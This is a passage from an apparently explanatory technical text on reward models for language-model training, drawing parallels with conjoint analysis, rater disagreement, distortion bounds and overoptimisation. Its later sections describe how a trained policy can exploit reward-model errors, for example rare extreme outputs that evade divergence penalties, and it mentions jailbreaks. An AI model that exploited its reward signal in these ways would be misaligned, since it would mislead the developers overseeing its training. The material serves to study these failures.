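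| Model size | Target for each prompt's average score | Pairwise accuracy | Average rating of kept replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the models without a target for the average score are the most accurate on pairs, but they select worse replies than the models with the correct target. At the larger size, the replies they select are rated 0.118 points lower on average. This is about an eighth of the possible gain over random selection, since random selection would give an average rating of 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81. The smaller model with the correct target also selects better replies than the larger, more accurate model without one.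 The differences in accuracy are less than a percentage point and may not be meaningful, but the model with the correct target selected better replies for every seed.

A second experiment compares the same kind of regression with Bradley-Terry training. At the larger size, the regression model with correct averages beat the Bradley-Terry model by 0.180 points when selecting across prompts. When each model picked the best of four replies to the same prompt, the difference was only 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the advantage across prompts comes from training the regression model on ratings, which contain information about the zero point. The Bradley-Terry model learned only from which reply to a prompt was preferred, and such comparisons leave that information out.

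### Subtracting the prompt average

Bradley-Terry training leaves the prompt offsets undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried removing them from the scores of six existing reward models, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings. They had two small language models write twelve reference replies to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of those replies from each candidate's score. This does not change pairwise accuracy or best-of-n selection.

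Subtracting the averages made selection across prompts worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy on the RMGAP benchmark. Half of the replies it had selected were replaced, with replies rated 3.31 on average giving way to replies rated 2.65, and it lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. For the AI judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which rate replies directly, the drops were 0.10 and 0.22 points. Subtracting the averages also reduced the share of selected replies that followed explicit formatting and content instructions, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

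So the offsets of these reward models contain useful information, even where the training objective did not determine them. A likely reason is that one network scores every prompt. If it learns to give low scores to replies that miss the point, it will give all four replies low scores when they all miss the point. This explanation fits the finding that the models' average scores for prompts correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. The correlations were no higher than 0.15 when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction.

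Subtracting the average score of the reference replies assumes that those replies are, on average, equally good for every prompt. Conjoint analysts make a similar assumption when they treat buying nothing as a common zero. The assumption is more plausible for one shopper who sees several menus of watches than for replies to an easy question and a hard one. On a hard question, the reference replies and the candidates may all be poor, and subtraction then hides that the candidates are poor.

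A developer who wants training data on hard prompts may prefer to keep the best reply to each prompt, because keeping the replies with the highest ratings overall favours prompts that existing models already answer well. On HelpSteer, people's ratings vary considerably between prompts, so a reward model scores higher on a measure based on average rating if it finds the prompts with good replies.

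It is also unclear whether training on better-selected data produces better models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between policies trained on data selected with raw scores and those trained on data selected with centred scores. But neither kind of policy clearly improved on the model it started from, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

A fixed acceptance threshold is also risky because a score may not mean the same thing on new data. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the replies in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of the replies in a related dataset, HelpSteer2. Developers need some absolute ratings from the new data to set such a threshold, however accurate the reward model is on pairs.

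## When raters disagree: whose preferences the fitted utility represents

Reward models learn from many people, who often want different things. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless gives each reply a single utility and treats every difference between raters as noise. It still produces scores when raters disagree systematically, but the reply with the highest score may not be the one most raters prefer.

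### The majority's second choice

Suppose 60% of raters rank reply A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A, and each always chooses the reply they rank higher. Raters judge each pair equally often.

| | Raters' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, B and C. Yet the fitted utilities are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so a developer who picks the highest score picks B. B scores highest because it has the highest average win rate. It beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. A beats each rival 60% of the time, and C's average is 20%. These averages are called Borda scores.

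Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a mixed population ranks options by Borda score, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often. The reason lies in a property that the hand-worked fit used: at the maximum of the likelihood, each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. If $r_a$ is the fitted score of option $a$, and $p_{ac}$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $c$, then

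$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}p_{ac}$$

Now add one half to both sides. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the left side becomes $F(r_a)$, where

$$F(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma(t-r_c)$$

and the sum runs over all the options, $a$ included. This is the same function for every option, and it increases with $t$. An option with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The argument does not require the shares $p_{ac}$ to come from people with the same utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instruction the rater was following, if some raters looked for helpful replies and others for harmless ones.

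Maximising pairwise accuracy gives a different order from maximising likelihood. The order A, B, C agrees with 60%, 60% and 100% of the choices on the three pairs, or 73.3% overall, while the fitted order B, A, C agrees with only 66.7%. Accuracy is highest when a model matches the majority on every pair, but the likelihood is highest when B scores above A, because of B's unanimous wins over C. In this population, a developer who chose between reward models by accuracy could get a different best reply from one who chose by likelihood.

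Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with its unchanged 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how a reward model learns could influence it this way.

### Two populations with the same choices

Whether B is a bad choice depends on how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. When raters differ, a natural measure of a reply's quality is its average utility across raters. The table shows two populations whose members rank the replies as above.

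| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: 60% of raters | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| First population: 40% of raters | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **First population: average** | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Second population: 60% of raters | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Second population: 40% of raters | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Second population: average** | 3.6 | 7.0 | 1.6 |

In the first population, the majority strongly prefers A and the minority hardly minds which reply it gets, so A is best on average. In the second, the majority likes B nearly as much as A, while the minority finds A useless, so B is best on average. Both populations make the same choices in every comparison, so a developer who knew the exact choice shares could rule out C, since everyone prefers B to it, but could not tell whether A or B was better.

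Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that learns from such comparisons, however many comparisons it uses. For any rule that turns the choice shares into scores, there is some population whose average utilities follow a different order from the scores.

They also show that the Bradley-Terry fit averages ranks rather than utilities. With three replies, a rater's first choice counts as 1, the second as one half and the last as 0. Averaging these values across raters gives the Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The fit therefore ranks replies as if every rater's second choice lay halfway between their best and worst, and as if the gap between best and worst were the same size for everyone. The second assumption is badly wrong in the first population, where that gap is 10 for the majority and 2 for the minority.

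The fitted utility ranks replies by their average utility across raters if raters' deviations from that average are independent between replies and have the same distribution for each reply, under a mild further condition. This assumption is plausible for small differences in taste, but it fails when one reply is much more divisive than the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to users' choices leads it to omit the grant, which saves most users a little time but deprives the poorer ones of information they need to pay for college.

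### Majorities and vote shares

Political scientists have had a similar argument about conjoint surveys. In a typical survey, respondents see two hypothetical candidates with randomly chosen attributes and vote for one. The standard summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE of being a woman is the average vote share of female candidates minus that of male candidates, where the other attributes and the opponent vary at random. An average vote share against random opponents is a Borda score in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears, so the AMCE is a difference between Borda scores.

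Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often interpret the AMCE as showing what a majority prefers, when it can indicate the opposite. An example with two attributes, gender and support for a tax cut, shows how this can happen.

| Rank | 60% of voters | 40% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, for the tax cut | Woman, for the tax cut |
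| 2 | Woman, for the tax cut | Woman, against |
| 3 | Man, against | Man, for the tax cut |
| 4 | Woman, against | Man, against |

Suppose 60% of voters choose candidates by their position on a tax cut and prefer men only when the candidates' positions match. The other 40% always prefer a woman. If the four kinds of candidate (men and women, for and against the tax cut) are equally common, women receive 52.5% of the vote on average and men 47.5%, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of being a woman is +5 percentage points. But 60% of voters would choose a man over an otherwise identical woman.

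Defenders of the AMCE accept this but argue that it measures the right thing, because strong preferences decide more votes than weak ones. The larger group acts on its preference for men only when both candidates take the same position on the tax cut, which happens in half of all contests, while the smaller group acts on its preference whenever a man faces a woman. A party can therefore use the AMCE to work out how nominating a woman would change its expected vote, but it would get the wrong winner if it used the AMCE to predict a contest between two candidates who differed only in gender.

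So the dispute is partly about which question to ask, and in elections and markets the decision being made usually determines the question. A company competing with a product like B would launch A and win 60% of buyers. Against a product like C, it would launch B and win all of them. It doesn't need to know how much pleasure each buyer gets. A chatbot's developer has no such obvious target. If one reply has to serve everyone, the developer must decide whether to please the majority, raise average utility or avoid very bad outcomes for a few, and a developer who fits a reward model makes that decision by default.

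### Which options raters compare

The intensity that a Borda score captures depends on the other options. In the election example, suppose that nine in ten candidates support the tax cut. Most contests are then between two candidates who support it, so the larger group votes on gender much more often. The AMCE of being a woman drops from +5 points to −4.6, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

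De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai say in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that the point matters in practice. Of the conjoint studies they reviewed, from political science journals between 2014 and 2018, 88% made every level of each attribute equally common, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the distribution they used. Real politicians' attributes are not randomly combined. Republicans, for example, seldom favour abortion rights.

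De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates. When all levels of each attribute were equally common, being a woman made almost no difference for congressional candidates (−0.09 points). When the profiles were weighted to resemble members of the 115th Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. The weighting made little difference for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes. They recommend either drawing the profiles from a realistic distribution or reweighting the results afterwards.

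In reward modelling, the options usually come from a language model, and its habits determine which comparisons are common. Return to the 60% who rank A over B over C and the 40% who rank B over C over A, and suppose that both replies in each comparison are independent draws from a policy that writes C with probability $c$. The Bradley-Terry fit now ranks replies by a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often it appears, with a reply's comparison against itself counting as half a win. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this weighted version. B's lead over A is

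$$0.4\,c-0.1\,(1-c)$$

which is positive when $c$ is more than one fifth. If the policy writes the three replies equally often, the fit ranks B first. If developers improve the policy so that it writes C only a tenth of the time, and then collect new comparisons from the same raters, the fit ranks A first.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a method can perform by its distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

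They consider one prompt at a time and assume an unlimited number of comparisons. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model, so a user with utilities $u$ and $v$ for two replies chooses the first with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u-v))$, where $\gamma$ is the same for everyone. The table shows the distortion when $\gamma$ is about 4.6, which means users choose a reply worth 0 over a reply worth 1 in 1% of cases.

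| Method | Policy free to change | Policy must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $\gamma$ |

To see why no method can do better than 2.34, suppose that 19% of users have a utility of 1 for one special reply and 0 for all the others. The remaining 81% have a utility of 0 for the special reply and 0.1 for each of the others. When the special reply is compared with any other, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so users overall split evenly. They also split evenly between any two of the other replies. With only one choice from each user, a method can therefore only guess which reply is special. Yet the special reply's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08,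 a ratio of 2.3. Making the majority's preference still weaker brings the ratio up to 2.34.

Nash learning from human feedback, which reaches this limit, does not fit a utility to each reply. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of direct comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, it would always write A if nothing restricted the policy. The proof of its guarantee rests on an inequality that holds for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

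$$\sigma\big(\gamma(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\gamma)-\tfrac12\big)\,v$$

Let $u$ be a user's utility from the Nash policy and $v$ their utility from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of the comparisons between the two, so the left side averages at least zero over users. The right side is linear in $u$ and $v$, so its average depends only on the two policies' average utilities. The highest average utility is therefore at most $\frac{\gamma/4}{\sigma(\gamma)-1/2}$ times the Nash policy's, a factor of 2.34 at a scale of $\gamma = 4.6$.

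RLHF does worse mainly because its scores depend on which pairs of replies raters compare most often. Suppose, still at a scale of 4.6, that 96% of users value a popular reply at 1, a passable one at 0.22 and a niche one at 0, while the other 4% value the niche reply at 1 and the other two at 0. Against the popular reply, the niche reply wins 4.9% of the time and the passable one 4.6%. If raters nearly always compare replies with the popular one, the fit therefore scores the niche reply above the passable one, even though the passable reply would win 70% of direct comparisons between the two and has a higher average utility (0.21 against 0.04).

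This does no harm if the trained policy can write the popular reply, which has the highest score. But if the starting policy almost never writes it and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting one, training shifts probability from the passable reply to the niche one. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if the two replies in a comparison are not independent draws. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

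These are all worst cases, so they do not show that RLHF loses this much in practice. It is still unknown how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared replies come from the starting policy, as they often do. The guarantees also weaken as users become more consistent (larger $\gamma$). The best possible distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\gamma/2$, because a user who never makes a mistake reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer one reply to another. Both populations in the table of utilities chose with perfect consistency, which is why their choices looked identical.

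### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend standard practice. They argue that RLHF works so well, even though it can reject a reply that a majority prefers to every other, because developers rarely have more than one person judge the same pair. If exactly one rater judges each pair of replies, a reply that wins all of its comparisons always gets the highest fitted utility, because it has $n-1$ wins among $n$ replies and no other reply can have as many.

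The proof is correct, but the "majority" in each pair is then a single person. In the example with A, B and C, suppose three different raters, chosen at random, each judge one pair. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, each reply wins once and the fit gives all three the same score. So the fit scores B highest slightly more often than A, although 60% of the population prefers A. If one rater judges all three pairs, the fit scores that rater's favourite highest.

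A reward model is also a single network trained on many prompts. If raters disagree in the same way on thousands of them, for instance over whether answers should be brief or detailed, the network will tend to average their labels. The result is again the Borda score of the whole rater population.

Xiao and colleagues call the protection largely incidental, a by-product of limited budgets. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks each reply by how many others it beats, which puts A first and also gives the highest pairwise accuracy. But in the table's second population, where B's average utility is 7.0 and A's is 3.6, choosing A would lose nearly half of the possible utility.

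### What repeated choices reveal

Conjoint analysts can often do better because they ask each respondent many questions and record who gave which answers. Hauser and colleagues' smartwatch survey, for example, had sixteen questions. Repeated answers make it practical to estimate a mixed logit, which lets utilities differ between people. If $\theta$ stands for a person's tastes and $f(\theta)$ for how common those tastes are, then

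$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\int \sigma\big(v_a(\theta)-v_b(\theta)\big)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Population-wide choice shares reveal only this average, but multiple answers from the same person reveal much more about $f$. In the example, 19% of users love one special reply and the other 81% mildly prefer any other. If each user compares the special reply with two different ordinary ones, 31% choose it both times, instead of the 25% expected from coin flips, which shows that opinion is divided. If each user makes three such comparisons, 23% choose the special reply every time and 19% never do, which suggests that the people who like it have the stronger preference. One comparison per user could not show either fact, even with millions of users.

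Sixteen answers are still too few to reliably estimate one respondent's partworths for a dozen features. Hierarchical estimation therefore treats each person's partworths as a draw from a population distribution, and estimates the partworths and the distribution together. The fewer or less consistent a person's answers, the closer their estimates are to the population average. A market simulator can then use each respondent's own estimates instead of those of a "typical" buyer who may not exist.

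With enough choices from every rater, the distortion in Gölz and colleagues' model would disappear, because the choices would reveal each rater's utilities up to an additive constant. But this assumes that all raters have the same utility scale. We can't tell from choices alone whether a rater feels strongly or answers carefully, so careful raters may get too much weight in the average. Averaging across people also still requires a judgment about how to compare their utilities.

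Reward modelling data often do not record which answers came from the same rater. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, developers usually combine annotators' choices anonymously, and the model receives only the prompt and the reply. Recording an anonymous code for each rater and asking every rater a few dozen questions would cost little more than collecting the same number of judgments from a larger crowd. Developers could then at least tell whether disagreement comes from noise or from groups of raters who want different things.

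### Different replies for different people

Once developers know which reply each person prefers, they may not have to choose a single reply for everyone. If the 60% receive A and the 40% receive B, average utility is 8.4 in the first population of the table and 7.6 in the second. Both averages are higher than any single reply can achieve, and developers don't need to know how strong anyone's preference is.

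Gölz and colleagues list several lines of work on this idea. Some researchers sort raters into clusters, train a reward model for each cluster and combine the models, for example by maximising the reward of the worst-off cluster. Others infer a few hidden variables for each user from that user's choices and make the reward depend on those variables. These methods need several choices from the same person, or other information about that person.

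The algorithm in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) needs only one comparison per user, provided that the system knows which groups each user belongs to. The groups might be beginners, older users or people who work from home, and they can overlap. Overlap makes the problem hard because someone who belongs to three groups can receive only one policy. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. After each comparison, it updates every group that user belongs to.

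Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result meets the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, measured against the best single policy for each group. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite reply and the policy is allowed to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

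They tested the algorithm on choices simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one choice per person. They also tested it on ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5, playing sixteen personas, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion in the worst-off group, averaged over runs.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
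| Nash learning, one policy for all | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No learning, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee example, learning one policy for everybody raised average utility but lowered it in several groups, and the worst-off group did worse than with no learning at all. No learning did badly on the answers about the sky, partly because two of the six answers were wrong and hardly any persona liked them best. The simulated raters never chose the option they had rated lower. The theory provides no guarantee in that case, so the low distortion is encouraging. But Brodkey and colleagues selected some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that treats groups differently. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing a reply.

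### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no information about raters. Their distributional preference learning gives each reply a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each reply, and the chance of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

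where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between raters, so it does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

The extra parameters let the model match the choices between A, B and C almost perfectly. It gives A a slightly higher mean than the others and a very large spread, and gives B and C small spreads, with B's mean just above C's. A then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B nearly always beats C. The model correctly identifies A as the divisive reply. But selecting by the mean picks A, while selecting by a pessimistic estimate, such as the lowest 1% of the distribution, picks B. The same distributions fit both populations in the table of utilities, so the developer can't use them to determine which selection rule is better.

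In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the labels marked the more helpful reply and half the more harmless one, without telling the models which standard each label followed. In the original data, a model could usually infer the standard from the prompt, because harmlessness labels mostly came with requests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

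| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, scored by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show two ways of scoring the output of the same distributional model, which predicts probabilities for ten levels of utility. Both scores have the same pairwise accuracy on helpfulness, but the cautious score ranks the harmful answer first less than half as often as the mean does. The distributional model did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one when scored by the mean, so the improvement comes from the cautious scoring, not from modelling disagreement alone.

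The model also estimates the share of variation in utility that a reply's text explains. For the ten-level version, this share was 63% with helpfulness labels alone, 53% with harmlessness labels alone and 41% with both. Developers could take a drop like this as a sign that their labels mix two standards, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater followed.

Penalising divisive replies suits jailbreaks, where one of the two standards should act as a veto. It is less suitable when raters disagree because they have different needs. Information about a college grant for low-income students is also divisive, so the rule could suppress it just as it suppresses a harmful answer. Before using the rule, developers would have to read the replies with the largest spreads and find out what the raters disagreed about.

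## When the optimiser produces the options

After enough training updates, a language model may write replies unlike any that raters compared. The reward model's accuracy on the old replies then doesn't measure its accuracy on the new ones. Conjoint analysis of product preferences avoids this problem because the analyst fixes the options before the survey. The survey shows each feature level often enough to estimate its value, every product the company might launch combines those levels, and the company chooses only once.

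Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of gap between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. Here, the reward model's own mistakes help cause the shift. If it overrates flattery, training produces more flattering replies, so a larger share of the replies it scores are the kind it scores least accurately.

### Overrated products

A milder form of the problem appears even when the list is fixed. In the normal case at 75% accuracy, the errors in the scores average zero over all replies but are positive on average for the replies that win. The best of 16 has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25, so it is overrated by 1.25 standard deviations. The best of 100 is overrated by 1.77. Average quality still rises with more draws, but only half as much as the average score.

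Conjoint analysts run the same risk when they search a long list of possible products for the most profitable ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, studied a vending machine that holds ten kinds of meal box. They estimated partworths from a survey of 45 students, simulated customers from the estimates, and used a sample of 30 simulated customers to choose ten meals out of 200. The highest predicted revenue for any selection was 7.46 yuan per customer, but that selection earned 6.65 from new simulated customers.

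Their remedy is to choose the products that would earn the most in the worst case if customers' utilities could shift by a limited average amount. As they allowed larger shifts, predicted revenue fell to 7.23 yuan, while revenue from new customers rose to 6.93 yuan. The chosen meals became cheaper and more widely liked, so less revenue depended on any one estimate.

The advantage over the ordinary method grew with the amount of search. With the size of the shift tuned on separate customers, the advantage rose from 0.03 yuan with one product in the machine to 0.30 with ten, and from 0.16 with 50 candidate meals to 0.30 with 200. It shrank with more data, from 0.73 yuan with ten sampled customers to 0.07 with a hundred. We would expect this pattern if search picks out overestimates. An older robust method did almost equally well in the main comparison (6.947 yuan against 6.951), so the benefit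 doesn't depend on this particular adversary.

But every meal combined levels the survey had covered, and the simulated customers came from the survey's estimates, so the adversary had to guard only against errors of a fairly predictable size. A policy, by contrast, can write a reply with a feature that appears in none of the comparisons, and the reward model's error on that reply could be almost any size.

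The nearest equivalent for reward models is pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious estimate of the reward instead of the best guess. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives performance guarantees for both. The guarantee for the best guess requires data that cover every policy the reward model might rate highest, while the pessimistic guarantee requires less coverage. But pessimism is harder to implement, because the developer needs to know in advance roughly how far the best available reward model is from the truth.

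### How likely are very large errors?

Whether quality keeps rising under a harder search depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that a reply's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that quality has a standard normal distribution. Compare two reward models whose errors both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One has normal errors. The other's errors have the density

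$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2}$$

which is heavy-tailed: the chance of an error above $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The table gives the average quality of replies with a given score.

| Score | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
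| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

Up to a score of 3, the heavy-tailed model predicts quality better than the model with normal errors. Most of its errors are very small, and it orders 79% of random pairs correctly, against 75% for the other model. Above 3, its predictions get steadily worse. The highest-scoring of ten replies typically scores about 2, and replies with that score have an average quality of 1.24. The highest-scoring of a thousand typically scores about 7, and average quality at that score is below 0.77. A developer who chose between these two reward models by pairwise accuracy would therefore choose the one that fails when it selects from a very large number of replies.

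A reply with a score of 10, the sum of its quality and its error, shows why. With normal errors, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, which is far more probable than a 10 and a 0. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is about 10,000 times less likely than an error near zero, while a quality of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than average quality. The most likely explanation is therefore a reply of average quality with an error of about 10.

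*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns. The results describe the average quality of replies that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average falls back to that of unselected replies. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

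### Penalties on divergence

Developers hope the divergence penalty will keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence and no gain in quality.

Their construction applies to the heavy-tailed model in the table. If the policy is changed to write replies scoring above 1,000 one time in a thousand, with the relative frequencies of all other replies unchanged, its average score rises by 1.5, because those high-scoring replies average about 1,500. The divergence is only about 0.014, since the policy so seldom behaves differently. Raising the average score by the same amount by shifting the whole distribution of quality upwards would require a divergence of 1.125, nearly eighty times as much. The penalty therefore favours rare, extreme exploitation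 of errors over real improvement.

Such policies exist by the theorem, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, and that quality might grow too. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and found that the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for strings of text that one of the reward models would overrate. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring, but the search could try only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

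Optimising a policy against a reward model can eventually lower the true quality of its outputs, an effect called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, reports the best-known measurement, using another reward model to measure true quality. As optimisation moved the policy further from its starting point, true quality eventually declined, even though the policy was still being optimised for higher scores. This decline would not be expected if the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality.

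Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption is the one that fails. Light-tailed errors can do as much harm as heavy-tailed ones if they are larger for some kinds of reply than for others. In one of their examples, quality is again standard normal. Replies with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But almost all of the highest scores belong to ordinary replies with large positive errors, because a very good reply's score is exactly equal to its quality. The average quality of replies scoring above a threshold never exceeds 1, however high the threshold is.

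Something similar could easily happen with text. A reward model may be accurate on plain, careful answers and erratic on long or emphatic ones. A search for high scores will then select long or emphatic answers. Another possibility, which Kwa and colleagues don't rule out, is that the reward models in the 2022 experiments had heavier tails than the two they examined.

Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, as the transformation in the section on scale does for very high scores. Bounding doesn't help if the bounded score still ranks bad replies first. It can also distort the goal when true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its developers capped the reward.

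### A small error and a large regret

The title of a 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues states the general problem: low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy the developer could have trained with the true reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. It resembles the example of disastrous replies in the discussion of best-of-n selection, but involves training instead of selection.

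Suppose the starting policy writes good replies 99% of the time and disasters 1% of the time. A good reply has a true reward of 0 and a disaster has −1. The reward model scores good replies correctly but gives disasters +1. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's replies is only 0.04. The table uses the formula for the best policy at each penalty weight $\beta$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Disasters after training |
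|---|---|
| No training | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Every row uses the same reward model, with the same accuracy on the starting policy's replies. The rows differ in how much the developer relies on the model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that separates the reward model's error from the effect of the shift. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r$ the fitted one and $\rho$ the distribution of the outputs that people labelled. Then

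$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C\;\operatorname{Var}_\rho(r^*-r)$$

where regret counts the divergence penalty as well as the true reward. The variance measures the reward model's error on the labelled outputs. The coverage factor $C$ compares $\rho$ with the policies that would result from training on $r$, on $r^*$ or on any weighted average of the two. It is the largest factor by which any of these policies makes an output more common than it was among the labelled ones.

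In the example with $\beta$ at 0.2, the labelled outputs come from the starting policy, and training on $r$ raises the share of disasters from 1% to 60%, so $C$ is 60. The variance is 0.0396, which gives a bound of 5.9, while the actual regret is about 1.0. Although the bound is loose, it shows that a test of accuracy on the labelled outputs is incomplete, because such a test can estimate the variance but gives no information about $C$.

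A conjoint design keeps the equivalent of $C$ low because the company launches a product built from feature levels that respondents saw many times. Reward modellers can't do this in advance without knowing what outputs the trained model will produce.

### Reward variance and slow training

Training for too long risks overoptimisation. Within a limited training budget, an accurate reward model can also fail by barely improving the policy.

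Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this kind of training, make an output more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average. In the simplest case, each output $y$ has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$, its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, and there is no divergence penalty. Following the exact gradient then gives

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

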